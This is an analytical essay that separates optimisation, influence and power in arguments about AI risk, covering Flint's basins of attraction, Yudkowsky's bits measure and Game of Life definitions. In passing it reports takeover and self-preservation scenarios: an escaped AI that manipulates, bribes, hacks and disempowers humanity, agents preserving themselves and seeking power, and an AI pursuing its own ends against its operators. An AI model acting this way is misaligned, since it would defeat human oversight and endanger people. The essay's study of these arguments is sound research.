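# Optimisation power and influence in arguments about AI risk

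## What do optimisation, influence and power mean, and why are they confused?

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, optimisation means moving some part of the world towards particular outcomes. A "powerful optimiser" is a system that does this strongly, and many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous start by describing the AI as one. Much of this usage goes back to online essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the concept lets people discuss dangerous machines without first settling whether a machine is "really intelligent", because a mechanical process that wipes out humanity is just as deadly whatever people call it.

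Optimisation still has no agreed meaning. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, describes it on its page *Optimization* as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states of the world. In *Defining optimization*, the group acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition. "Powerful optimiser" is even less precise. It can mean that a system steers well, that it searches hard, that its actions have large effects, or that it could do a great deal with the means it has. Comparing a thermostat, an asteroid and a head of state is enough to distinguish most of these meanings.

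### A thermostat

A room has a heater and a thermostat set to 20 degrees Celsius. The temperatures the room might have at midnight make up the outcome space, which must contain more than one possibility for anything to count as steering. Ranking these temperatures by their closeness to 20 degrees gives a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The word "preference" is slightly misleading, since a thermostat doesn't prefer anything. The ordering describes which way the system pushes, whether or not any mind holds it. The few temperatures within half a degree of the setting form the target set, the small set of outcomes towards which the system tends. The default distribution gives the probabilities of the various temperatures if the thermostat did nothing or were absent. On a January night, most of that probability might lie between 8 and 14 degrees, with almost none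 near 20.

Without a ranking of outcomes, nobody can tell a success from a failure. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes, so ending up with a pineapple pizza is a blunder for Alice but a success for Bob. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may likewise push events in opposite directions.

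Comparing an outcome with the default distribution helps avoid a different mistake, which is crediting a system with an outcome that would have happened without it. In July, for example, the room may stay at 20 degrees even with the thermostat unplugged.

The thermostat also corrects for disturbances, which a heater left at a fixed setting that happens to suit the room does not. If someone opens a window, the temperature falls, the heater runs for longer, and the room warms up again. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its account of optimisation on this tendency to recover. In its examples, a sleeping dog moved a few inches still finds its water bowl when it wakes, and a tree that loses a piece of bark keeps growing upwards. If someone takes down some walls of a half-built house at night, the builders put them up again the next day.

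An optimising system is a whole physical system that tends towards a target set of states from many starting points and despite disturbances. A room with a heater and a thermostat is one example. The thermostat and heater are the optimiser, the part that an observer can credit with the optimisation. Not every optimising system has such a part. For example, Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of a tree optimises and which part is optimised.

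So the thermostat steers one variable well. Very little else hangs on it. If it breaks, somebody puts on a jumper.

### An asteroid

Influence is how much outcomes depend on what a system does, whether or not the system directs them towards any particular result. An asteroid ten kilometres across, on course for the Earth, has a lot of influence, because which species survive, what the climate is like and whether there are any cities all depend on whether it arrives.

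The asteroid doesn't direct them towards any particular outcome. A small push, early enough, would make it miss, and nothing about the asteroid would put it back on course. Flint says the same of a satellite, which has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge, and of billiard balls, which come to rest in a very different arrangement if someone shifts one while they are still moving. Anyone can invent a ranking with hindsight that puts a scorched planet at the top, but it would not have helped predict what the asteroid would do after the push.

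People also have this undirected kind of influence. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point to the current mass extinction, which humans are causing without having set out to. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, a philosophical study of social power, describes a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief who sees the wallet and robs him. The robbery would not have happened if the man had not taken out his wallet, so he helped cause it, but it achieved nothing he wanted.

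### A head of state

Power is the range of outcomes a system could bring about if it chose to, whether or not it does. A president, for example, can dismiss ministers, veto laws and order an army to move. On a day when she does none of these things, events may go much as they would have if she had slept through it, but she still has as much power as she had the day before.

Abizadeh, who treats the capacity to obtain what one might want as central to power, gives the example of the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Victorian law gave Mill authority over his wife. He deplored this authority and perhaps refused to use it, but he still had it and could not give it up unless the law changed.

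Mill had this authority because of his position, not his abilities. Position here means the resources, authority, trust and access that a system has to act with. It can change overnight while ability stays the same. A president loses command of the armed forces when her successor takes the oath, though she is as capable as she was the day before.

Optimisation is about where a system pushes, influence is about how much depends on it, and power is about what it could do. These properties are connected. A thermostat with no influence over a room's temperature could not steer it, and a president's power is of interest mostly because she might use it. But we can infer very little about the others from a high degree of one. Scope also matters as much as degree, since a system can have complete control of a room's temperature without controlling anything else.

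### Why the words run together

The confusion is partly one of vocabulary. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines "optimisation power" as a measure, in bits, of how improbable it was that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would occur by default. "Power" here means roughly what it does in "a powerful microscope", whereas in politics it means the kind of power a president has. Moving from "this system has great optimisation power" to "this system has great power" therefore changes the meaning of "power". People also use "optimisation power" for search effort, meaning the computation, trials or selection that goes into finding a good option. This differs from Yudkowsky's measure because a long search can end in a poor result.

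Political theory doesn't supply a clean notion to contrast with the technical one either. The essay *Power and Luck* discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's definition of power as, roughly, the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in a direction one desires. This definition combines ability, difference made and desired direction. It may be a good account of what makes a politician powerful, but it is a bad starting point for asking whether a machine with one of these ingredients must have the others.

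*Optimization & AI Risk*, an undated forum post presented as exploratory, shows how easily the terms can be confused. It starts by summarising the view that intelligence is optimisation and that too much optimisation is bad. A few sentences later, it equates a person's "capacity to optimize" with how much intelligence, money or power that person has. Money does help people bring about unlikely things, but a lottery winner gains money without gaining any skill. A theory of what makes AI dangerous should distinguish between these two kinds of gain.

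A deeper source of confusion is that success depends on both skill and means, so it is evidence of the two combined. *Optimization*, by Yudkowsky, uses a Toyota Corolla as its example of a difficult target. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of the car's atoms would be a vehicle of any kind, so the car's existence is excellent evidence that some process was optimising for it. It is much weaker evidence of how skilled any particular person was. A commenter under the essay said they could perhaps build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but could manage only a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle, on a desert island. The commenter's skill is the same in both places, but someone who saw only the two products would think one maker was far more skilled than the other.

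Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason to speak of "optimization processes" and not simply of optimisers, because building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a construction crew. That is a fair answer about power plants, but it credits the achievement to something much bigger than a mind, whereas arguments about AI risk are usually about what one system, or one family of systems, would do if people switched it on.

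The most familiar example is a superintelligent AI that has escaped control. Bengio and colleagues describe how such an AI might plan carefully, acquire resources and skills, gain influence in society by manipulating public opinion, bribing and hacking, and finally disempower humanity, for instance with engineered bioweapons. This AI steers towards a target, changes the whole world and has a vast range of things it could do. Because it has all three properties, the example cannot show whether having one leads to having the others. One detail suggests that the properties have separate sources. Until capable robots are common, the AI would have to rely on people to act in the physical world, and Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that it would persuade a dictator to act on its behalf. Its reach would then come from the dictator's office, although the AI did the persuading.

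The confusion matters because the arguments are meant to show that people are likely to build such a system, not just to describe one. They therefore have to get from properties that developers will plausibly produce to properties that would be catastrophic. An argument may establish one property and conclude another, and using the same word for both makes the missing step hard to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that Stockfish, a chess program, steers chessboards better than any human being. No one concludes that it could outmanoeuvre a government, because it is so obviously limited to chess. If a general-purpose AI is also narrow in some way, that is harder to see. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) complains that few versions of the argument that AI will seek power include much discussion of what "power" means.

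### Three inferences about AI

Some writers infer that an AI will have a large influence on the world from the premise that it optimises strongly, meaning that it steers well. Yudkowsky made this inference in 2008, when he called the notion of a powerful optimisation process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He added that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future could do neither to any great extent. Dovetail likewise attributes the danger of powerful AI to its ability to optimise its environment strongly.

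Another argument goes from good optimisation to power-seeking. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means, such as resources and power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates this with stock examples. An agent that no longer exists cannot fetch the coffee or make paperclips, so almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. Resources, information and better reasoning are also useful for almost any goal. Tarsney treats all of these as ways of having or gaining power. Getting from power-seeking to catastrophe takes two more premises, which he states separately. The first is that developers could not be very confident, before releasing an AI, that they had trained the tendency to seek power out of it. The second is that a superhuman AI that valued power would put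 humanity at risk.

Thorstad sees a gap earlier in the argument. The claim that power would help agents reach many goals is weaker than the claim that they will pursue it. Thorstad holds that the argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Some arguments also infer power over people from intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of their book in Reason magazine, objects that this definition assumes what the book has to prove, since an economist can understand markets without directing them.

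In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes running into the same difficulty in a conversation. Someone asked him what intelligence was, and he answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel granted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. He argues that a president is powerful chiefly because of the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate, and that physicists do not run the world. He allows that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that training AI systems to be very good at particular valuable tasks, such as coding, gives them much power.

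## What does it mean for a system to move the world towards a target?

All three arguments start from an AI that steers the world well, so they need an account of steering that doesn't already assume a powerful AI. Flint gives one in *The ground of optimization*. An optimising system tends towards a target set of configurations, each a complete arrangement of the system's parts. The configurations from which it does so form its basin of attraction. The basin must be larger than the target set, and the system must keep heading for the target despite disturbances.

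Flint acknowledges that mathematicians would describe nearly the same thing by saying that the system has an attractor. A critical review posted under the essay adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin of attraction merely gives it a new starting point. That is logically correct, but the clause also gives an observer a way to test the system, by disturbing it and seeing whether it comes back.

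### A program that recovers from tampering

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The program starts with the guess x = 1, and at each step it subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from the guess. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The guesses rise until the slope is almost zero, at about 1.41421.

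Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next guess is 4.54, and the guesses fall back towards the same answer. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable in a running web server, the server is likely to crash or send out something wrong, unless nothing uses that variable.

Flint puts every number the computer can store in this program's basin, but the basin is smaller than that. The program reaches its target from any positive number up to about 15. If someone overwrites the guess with −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there. From 100, each step overshoots by more than the last. These failures don't count against the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge. In Flint's terms, a system that crosses the edge "dies",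 and an existential catastrophe is life on Earth crossing the edge of its basin.

### Builders, balls and trees

A building crew moves bricks towards a target, much as the program moves a number towards one. Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, beds, electricity, materials, a blueprint and good reasons to do the work. Considered as a single physical system, the chamber and its contents tend towards configurations that contain the house in the blueprint. The builders can replace missing walls, but the system won't recover if someone scrambles its atoms so thoroughly that no builders remain.

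An optimising system need not contain anyone with a plan. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way down. It withstands changes to its position and speed, but very little else. A barrier across the slope will stop it, and a cube wouldn't roll at all.

If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. The system then recovers from more kinds of disturbance, which Flint counts as a stronger degree of optimisation. But the robot also makes the system vulnerable to tiny changes, hardly any of which would stop a plain ball from rolling. One flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and a flipped sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

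For the tree, Flint imagines a sealed cube of air and soil, 100 metres on each side. Nearly all the possible arrangements of the atoms inside would be diffuse gas, and only a tiny fraction would contain a fully grown tree. But if the cube contains a seed or a sapling, it will tend towards one of those few arrangements. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's eventual shape but not its tendency to reach full size. The tree can even sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. In 2020, Flint knew of no machine that could recover from comparable damage.

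The billiard balls and the satellite both fail the test. The balls are hard to predict, but the satellite is very predictable, so being able to forecast where a system will end up is not enough to make it an optimising system.

Some commenters objected that no closed physical system could pass the test, because entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls overall. Flint had conceded that any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas. The essay deals with this by setting a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) explains that an agent can reduce the entropy of one subsystem as long as the total doesn't fall, for example by releasing waste heat into its surroundings. On this view, a closed system can contain optimisation, but only of some part of it.

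### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three dimensions along which Flint compares optimising systems. It is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car may cope with being in the wrong lane but not with damage to the memory that holds its software.

Duality is how clearly an observer can divide the system into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises. A robot moving a vase has high duality because it can deal with many changes to the vase and the room, while small changes to the robot will stop the process. A tree has low duality because an observer can't clearly divide it in this way.

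A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few values in the robot's memory will make it move the vase to a different shelf. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to alter the genetic code in all of its cells at once. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different part of its valley.

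*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes robustness and retargetability exact by defining them in a much simpler world. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The grid has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, so the definitions can't assume one.

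Krakovna and Kumar place a pattern of live cells in various surroundings, which they call contexts. The pattern is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if the grid eventually reaches a state with property P from every context in C. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. The larger C is and the more restrictive P is, the more the pattern resembles an optimising system.

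One example is the "eater", a pattern that can destroy gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. If the board contains only an eater and gliders on a suitable course towards it, the eater ends up alone, so it resembles the ball in the valley. A glider resembles the satellite, since it doesn't return to its old path after something deflects it. A block of four live cells recovers from few disturbances. The rules restore a missing cell at the next step, because the gap has exactly three live neighbours, but a single extra cell beside the block can disrupt it.

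A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, within one fixed set of contexts, small changes can make it robust for any of those goals. A glider gun, which fires an endless stream of gliders, is retargetable because rotating it sends the gliders into a different quarter of the board. A computer built out of Life cells is also retargetable because changing its input changes its output.

These definitions are unfinished. Krakovna and Kumar left out duality because they found it hard to distinguish from retargetability, and they did not settle how to measure the size of a context set, a target or a change. They had first counted the empty board as an optimising system because small clumps of cells die out on it, but withdrew the example when they realised that every finite pattern would qualify by the same reasoning.

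Krakovna and Kumar's most interesting suggestion is that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change can redirect a system, its surroundings may make that change by chance. The Life computer, for example, is not robust in contexts that alter its input. Similarly, if developers can easily redirect an AI system, other people could redirect it too, but a system that resists every disturbance to its goal would also resist correction. They asked which property is the greater concern for alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and left the question open.

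### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint's emphasis on recovery helps with two objections to an older kind of definition, in which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up higher than it would have if the system had been absent or had acted randomly. Yudkowsky's measure in bits is one such definition.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples to the older definition in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). A cap screwed onto a bottle keeps far more water inside than would otherwise be there, so the definition seems to make the cap an optimiser of water in bottles. Filan thought the cap was just a rigid object that some other optimiser had designed. He admitted this example was not very strong, because Yudkowsky's account can exclude anything easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser.

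The other example was Filan's liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him with much more money. But it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance, because it influences the balance without steering it. The older definition counts this influence as steering because it depends only on how much difference the liver makes and on a ranking that an onlooker has chosen.

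Flint excludes the bottle cap because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water stays in the bottle if it starts there, but a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. One commenter objected that this rule would also exclude a highly capable AI that only wanted to keep a chess set in a certain position and stopped caring once anyone disturbed it. That looks like a gap in the rule, since preventing a disturbance can take as much skill as repairing one.

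Flint's reply about the liver is more radical. A person trying to make money forms an optimising system together with the economy, because the person can overcome many obstacles. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint rejects the question of whether it is the part that "does" the optimising, and compares this to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Flint recommends giving up the concept of an optimiser and asking only whether the whole is an optimising system.

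This concedes more than the example requires. Filan was definite that the liver does not optimise his income, and a disturbance test supports him. If a thief empties the bank account, its owner may call the bank or take on extra work, but the liver carries on as before. A commenter on Filan's post similarly suggested that an optimiser needs some awareness of the thing it optimises, at least two ways of affecting it, and a connection between its awareness and its actions that tends to improve the thing. The liver fails the first condition because it senses the blood but not the bank account.

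Filan wanted a definition that referred to a system's internal workings. He worried that developers might train a neural network to choose actions and unknowingly produce one that runs its own search for actions that score well on some other metric. That metric might closely match the developers' reward during training but diverge from it later. Such a definition could let developers detect such a network without running it. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

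### Can an AI be "the optimiser"?

If we could never credit one part of a system with what the whole system does, we could not say that an AI was steering anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, attributes agency to a chess program because it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. On the strictest reading of Flint, the system that moves towards checkmate includes the program, its computer, the power supply and the people who keep it running.

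Flint doesn't go this far. The essay calls the robot in the valley the engine of optimisation, and duality would make no sense as a dimension if no system had any duality. The refusal applies to systems like trees, which don't divide into engine and object, and to organs or components that someone picks out of a larger agent. An AI could be more like the robot.

Flint's dimensions suggest that the better candidate for credit is the part where small changes redirect the system. Damaging either the robot's battery or its memory stops the ball from reaching the bottom, so damage alone won't identify that part. But small changes to the memory can also send the ball somewhere else, which changes to the battery can't do.

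Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its advertising. The campaign's aim would change if the managers gave new instructions or if the AI were retrained, so the managers and the AI share the credit for directing it. If the AI stopped following instructions and continued the campaign for its own ends, only changes to the AI would redirect it. It would then be true to call the AI the optimiser, which was at best half true before.

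Some researchers doubt that there is an objective answer even in cases like this. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency can only be judged relative to a frame of reference. The frame fixes where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. In an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include a whole neural network or just its last few layers. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be seen as having that as its goal.

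Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly conclude that predictive measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. They examine a measure used to assess whether a mouse in a maze is after cheese by how well that hypothesis predicts its moves. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. With two mice reacting to each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. It is also unclear whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry.

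The black hole case is not very troubling, because a mouse whose choices make no difference isn't steering. The ambiguity about goals is more serious. The goals "cheese" and "not being hungry" predict the same behaviour until someone offers the mouse bread. An AI's behaviour in testing may likewise fit several goals that would lead to different behaviour later.

The answer also depends on where people draw the boundaries between parts of a system, but that doesn't make every answer arbitrary. Once people agree to treat the AI model as one part and the company as another, they can find out by experiment which changes redirect the whole. The result is particularly relevant to arguments about AI risk. If an AI and a company together steer towards something harmful, the harm is the same whichever part is responsible for the steering. But an argument about what the AI would do after escaping the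 company depends on the AI carrying on the steering without it.

### Movement up an ordering

Dovetail's definition avoids this difficulty by not mentioning parts. *Optimization* defines an optimising system as one whose trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through, moves up a given ordering of states. The group uses the term "optimiser" only when it can attribute this movement to a specific region of the system.

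*Order-theoretic optimization*, by the same group, explains that an ordering must rank one of any two different states above the other. It must also be transitive, so if a is below b and b is below c, then a is below c. Time provides another ordering, because one of any two moments comes first. A ball rolling downhill optimises in this sense if lower positions rank higher.

Alex Altair illustrates the idea with an imaginary foggy planet in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). Probes land all over the planet and unexpectedly roll towards one another, into craters hidden by the fog. A rocket there is programmed to carry samples back to Earth. The ordering for the probes treats lower positions as better, while the ordering for the rocket puts states with the samples safely on Earth at the top and treats all other states as roughly equal. The ordering ranks each state by what it is,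 not by what it will lead to, so a loaded rocket waiting to launch ranks no higher than one that has exploded.

An ordering has an advantage over a target set when there is no natural finishing point. Someone who wants to make money has no final bank balance to reach, as Flint noticed, but more can still rank above less. But moving up an ordering doesn't imply any tendency to recover after a push. A system could rise by luck. Anyone could also take the states a system happened to pass through and call that sequence the ordering it was climbing. Altair considers this problem important but solved, and Dovetail says a good definition has to resolve it. Flint's test partly guards against it, because an ordering made up after the event gives no reason to expect the system to return after a push.

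*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a forum post, raises two further difficulties. One is deciding when to measure progress towards the target. A farmer who sows grain has less of it in April than in March, but much more in September. If optimisation requires an improvement at every step, farming does not count. If only the final state matters, someone has to choose the final date, and the post finds no choice that is natural in general.

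The other difficulty is that when outcomes are uncertain, comparing agents requires knowing how much each outcome is worth, as well as how the outcomes rank. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the third best, while another has a 99% chance of the second best and a 1% chance of the fourth. If the outcomes from best to worst are worth 10, 3, 2 and 0, the first agent averages 6 and the second about 3. If the second-best outcome is worth 9 instead, the second agent averages about 8.9 and does better than the first, although the ranking of outcomes hasn't changed.

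### Small targets and large effects

Neither Flint's definition nor Dovetail's requires a system to change much of the world. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley satisfies both, and so does a program that adjusts one number in a computer's memory. Flint's target set has to be small compared with the basin, but this ratio can be just as extreme for a marble as for a planet. Flint justifies paying special attention to optimising systems by "their potential to reshape the world", but the definition doesn't distinguish the systems that have this potential from those that don't.

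Robustness can lead to large effects when a system faces opposition. A commenter under Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle, which people could not expect to remove. Its target concerns one small piece of plastic, but to hold out against determined people it would need a good deal of influence over what they could do. How much influence a robust system needs therefore depends on what it is robust against. A thermostat needs a heater to cope with open windows, but it would need an army to cope with a government intent on keeping the room cold.

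The critical review under Flint's essay points out that the definition also fits pandemics and runaway global warming, so a theory of "optimisation risk" would have to cover them, even though they have little to do with AI and call for quite different remedies. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Adding learning brings the definition closer to what people fear about AI, though it still doesn't specify how large the effects would be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise holds that agency is not inherently risky but becomes dangerous when combined with other capabilities, such as deception.

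One reader tried in the comments to rebuild the core arguments about AI alignment from Flint's definition. In this scheme, a task is an environment and a target set of configurations, such as those in which someone has built a chair. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimising system for that target set. The object performs better the faster the system reaches the target set and the more disturbances the system withstands. Its intelligence is more general the more tasks it can solve, the more varied they are, and the better it performs on them.

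This gives AI risk arguments a way to attribute optimisation to one part of a system, which Flint's essay does not provide, by comparing the environment with and without that part. But the liver example is a problem here too, since adding a working liver to a body that lacks one may turn the person and the economy into a system for making money. The scheme also measures speed, robustness and variety, but not how much of the world changes. An AI could do very well on all three within a single workshop, building whatever anyone asked for and repairing it whenever someone knocked it over.

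## How is the strength of optimisation measured?

Flint's dimensions help to compare optimising systems, but they don't combine into a single figure for how strongly a system optimises. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* provides one, based on how small a target the system hit compared with everything it might have hit.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation requires a preference ordering and a default distribution. It adds up the default probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved. The sum is the chance that things would have turned out at least this well anyway.

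This chance is often tiny. As Yudkowsky points out, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. He therefore takes a logarithm. The optimisation power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the default probability. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the chance adds one bit.

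*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes, all equally likely by default. If a system achieves the second best, two of the eight outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, so the chance of doing at least that well by default is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because every outcome is at least as good. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

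Scores for independent results can be added together. If one system gets a 2-bit result and an unconnected system gets a 3-bit result, the default chance of getting results at least this good in both is 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, which corresponds to 5 bits.

The same behaviour can score differently in different circumstances. If an unheated room has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being within half a degree of 20°C on a January night, a thermostat that keeps it there scores about 10 bits. In July, when the chance might be 1 in 2, the thermostat scores 1 bit.

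The number of bits also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If the two settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the right one scores 1 bit, a tenth of the thermostat's score in January.

### What pure chance scores

A system that has no effect also gets a positive score on average. If one of the eight outcomes comes up at random, the possible scores range from 0 to 3 bits and average about 1.09.

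On a continuous scale with no ties, the average is higher. A random result is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the default distribution, so the chance of doing at least as well, q, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The average of −log₂ q over that range is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

A system that averages 1.44 bits on such a scale has done no better than the default, and one that averages 1 bit has done worse. To compare systems fairly, we have to use the gain, which is the average score with the system minus the average score without it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note in their follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), that the raw average is zero only if a system is certain to produce the worst outcome.

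*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that affects the world only by sending messages to a person. It similarly requires a measure of the AI's power to be exactly zero if the messages have no effect. It also requires the measure to track steering rather than luck. Yudkowsky's raw score fails the first requirement, but the gain passes it because an adviser whom everybody ignores doesn't change the probabilities.

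Luck can still mislead us about any single result, since about one in every 1,024 will score 10 bits or more by chance. Yudkowsky argues that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimisation process. One commenter thought this repeated a common mistake about p-values, which give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if only chance were at work. To weigh the evidence, we also need to know how probable the actual result would be if an optimiser were present. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there isn't one. The commenter is right, but the score still correctly measures how high the result ranks in the ordering, whatever caused it.

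### Where the ordering comes from

Calculating the score also requires knowing what the system was steering towards. Any sequence of 30 coin flips would score 30 bits if the possible sequences were ranked afterwards with that one at the top.

Yudkowsky argues that crediting a mind with a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal. A goal doesn't shorten the description of a random-looking sequence, because describing the goal means writing out the sequence. If a coin always lands heads, adding that the coin has a goal of landing heads only makes the description longer.

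*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a related idea into a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which can use a known utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) or a whole class of candidates. Rajcic and Søgaard criticised this measure with their mouse and black hole. They also want any such measure to distinguish being optimised towards a goal from having the capacity to reach it. Yudkowsky's score doesn't do this either, since it measures only what the system achieved. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) looks for a measure of intelligence that doesn't need an outsider to specify the reward.

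### Choosing the default

The simplest default treats all conceivable outcomes as equally likely, so the score depends on which outcomes people think to list. One commenter on the 2023 review imagined a list with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by a huge number of ways of breaking them. By that standard, everything in the universe would count as a very strong optimiser, because everything obeys the laws of physics.

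The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Suppose a program has to print the smallest whole number it can, and prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers and the program scores 33 bits. With room for twenty digits it scores 66 bits, although its task is no harder.

If the default is what would happen without the system, as with the thermostat, outcomes that break the laws of physics have almost no probability, so no system gets credit for avoiding them. But "without the system" can mean several things. Without its advertising AI, the company might have done no advertising, kept its human agency, or bought a rival AI. The AI's gain could be large compared with no advertising and close to zero compared with the rival.

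Two papers from 2026 use other reference points, but to judge catastrophes rather than to measure optimisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the value of the simplest probability distribution over states of the world. Its example from the video game Minecraft has 440 to the power of a billion possible states, and a program of 12 symbols makes them all equally likely. According to the paper, the resulting worlds are catastrophic but far better than the worst possible ones. This distribution would be a poor default for measuring optimisation, because an untouched landscape is so unlike a random heap of blocks that it would score an enormous number of bits even with no player present.

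*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead uses as its baseline the best policies open to an agent with no information about what people really want. This baseline is more demanding than random action, since an uninformed agent can still behave sensibly.

### Leaving out the agent but keeping the world

Using what would happen without the system as the default raises a further difficulty. In an example from Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and the visitor can predict the destination but not the turns. One possible default is a driver who turns at random at every junction, and the friend scores very well against that default.

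But the visitor expects to arrive whichever way the friend turns. Measured against that expectation instead of random driving, the arrival scores almost nothing. To construct the random driver, we must ignore the friend's goal of reaching the airport but keep everything else we know, including the streets and the car. We can do this only if we already know which part of the world is the agent. We can therefore use the measure to check a suspected optimiser, but not to find one.

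We also have to match outcomes with the system to outcomes without it. Strictly speaking, a tidy room with a robot in it is a different state of the world from a tidy room without one. The comparison works only if we ignore such details and classify the room as tidy or untidy.

### Does understanding a system remove its optimisation?

Another commenter on the review objected to using probabilities at all. Someone who writes an optimisation program knows where it will end up, so the result doesn't surprise them, but it would be odd if understanding the program made it less of an optimiser.

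The reply was an example about a room-tidying robot. Its builder puts the chance of the room becoming tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. The score depends on the builder's beliefs about the room without the robot, so knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce it.

This answers the objection as stated, but the score still depends on how confident the builder is. If the builder becomes more confident and puts the chance at one in a million, the same robot in the same room scores almost 20 bits. If the builder is completely certain, the score is infinite. Another participant complained that this makes optimisation power partly a fact about the observer's picture of the world.

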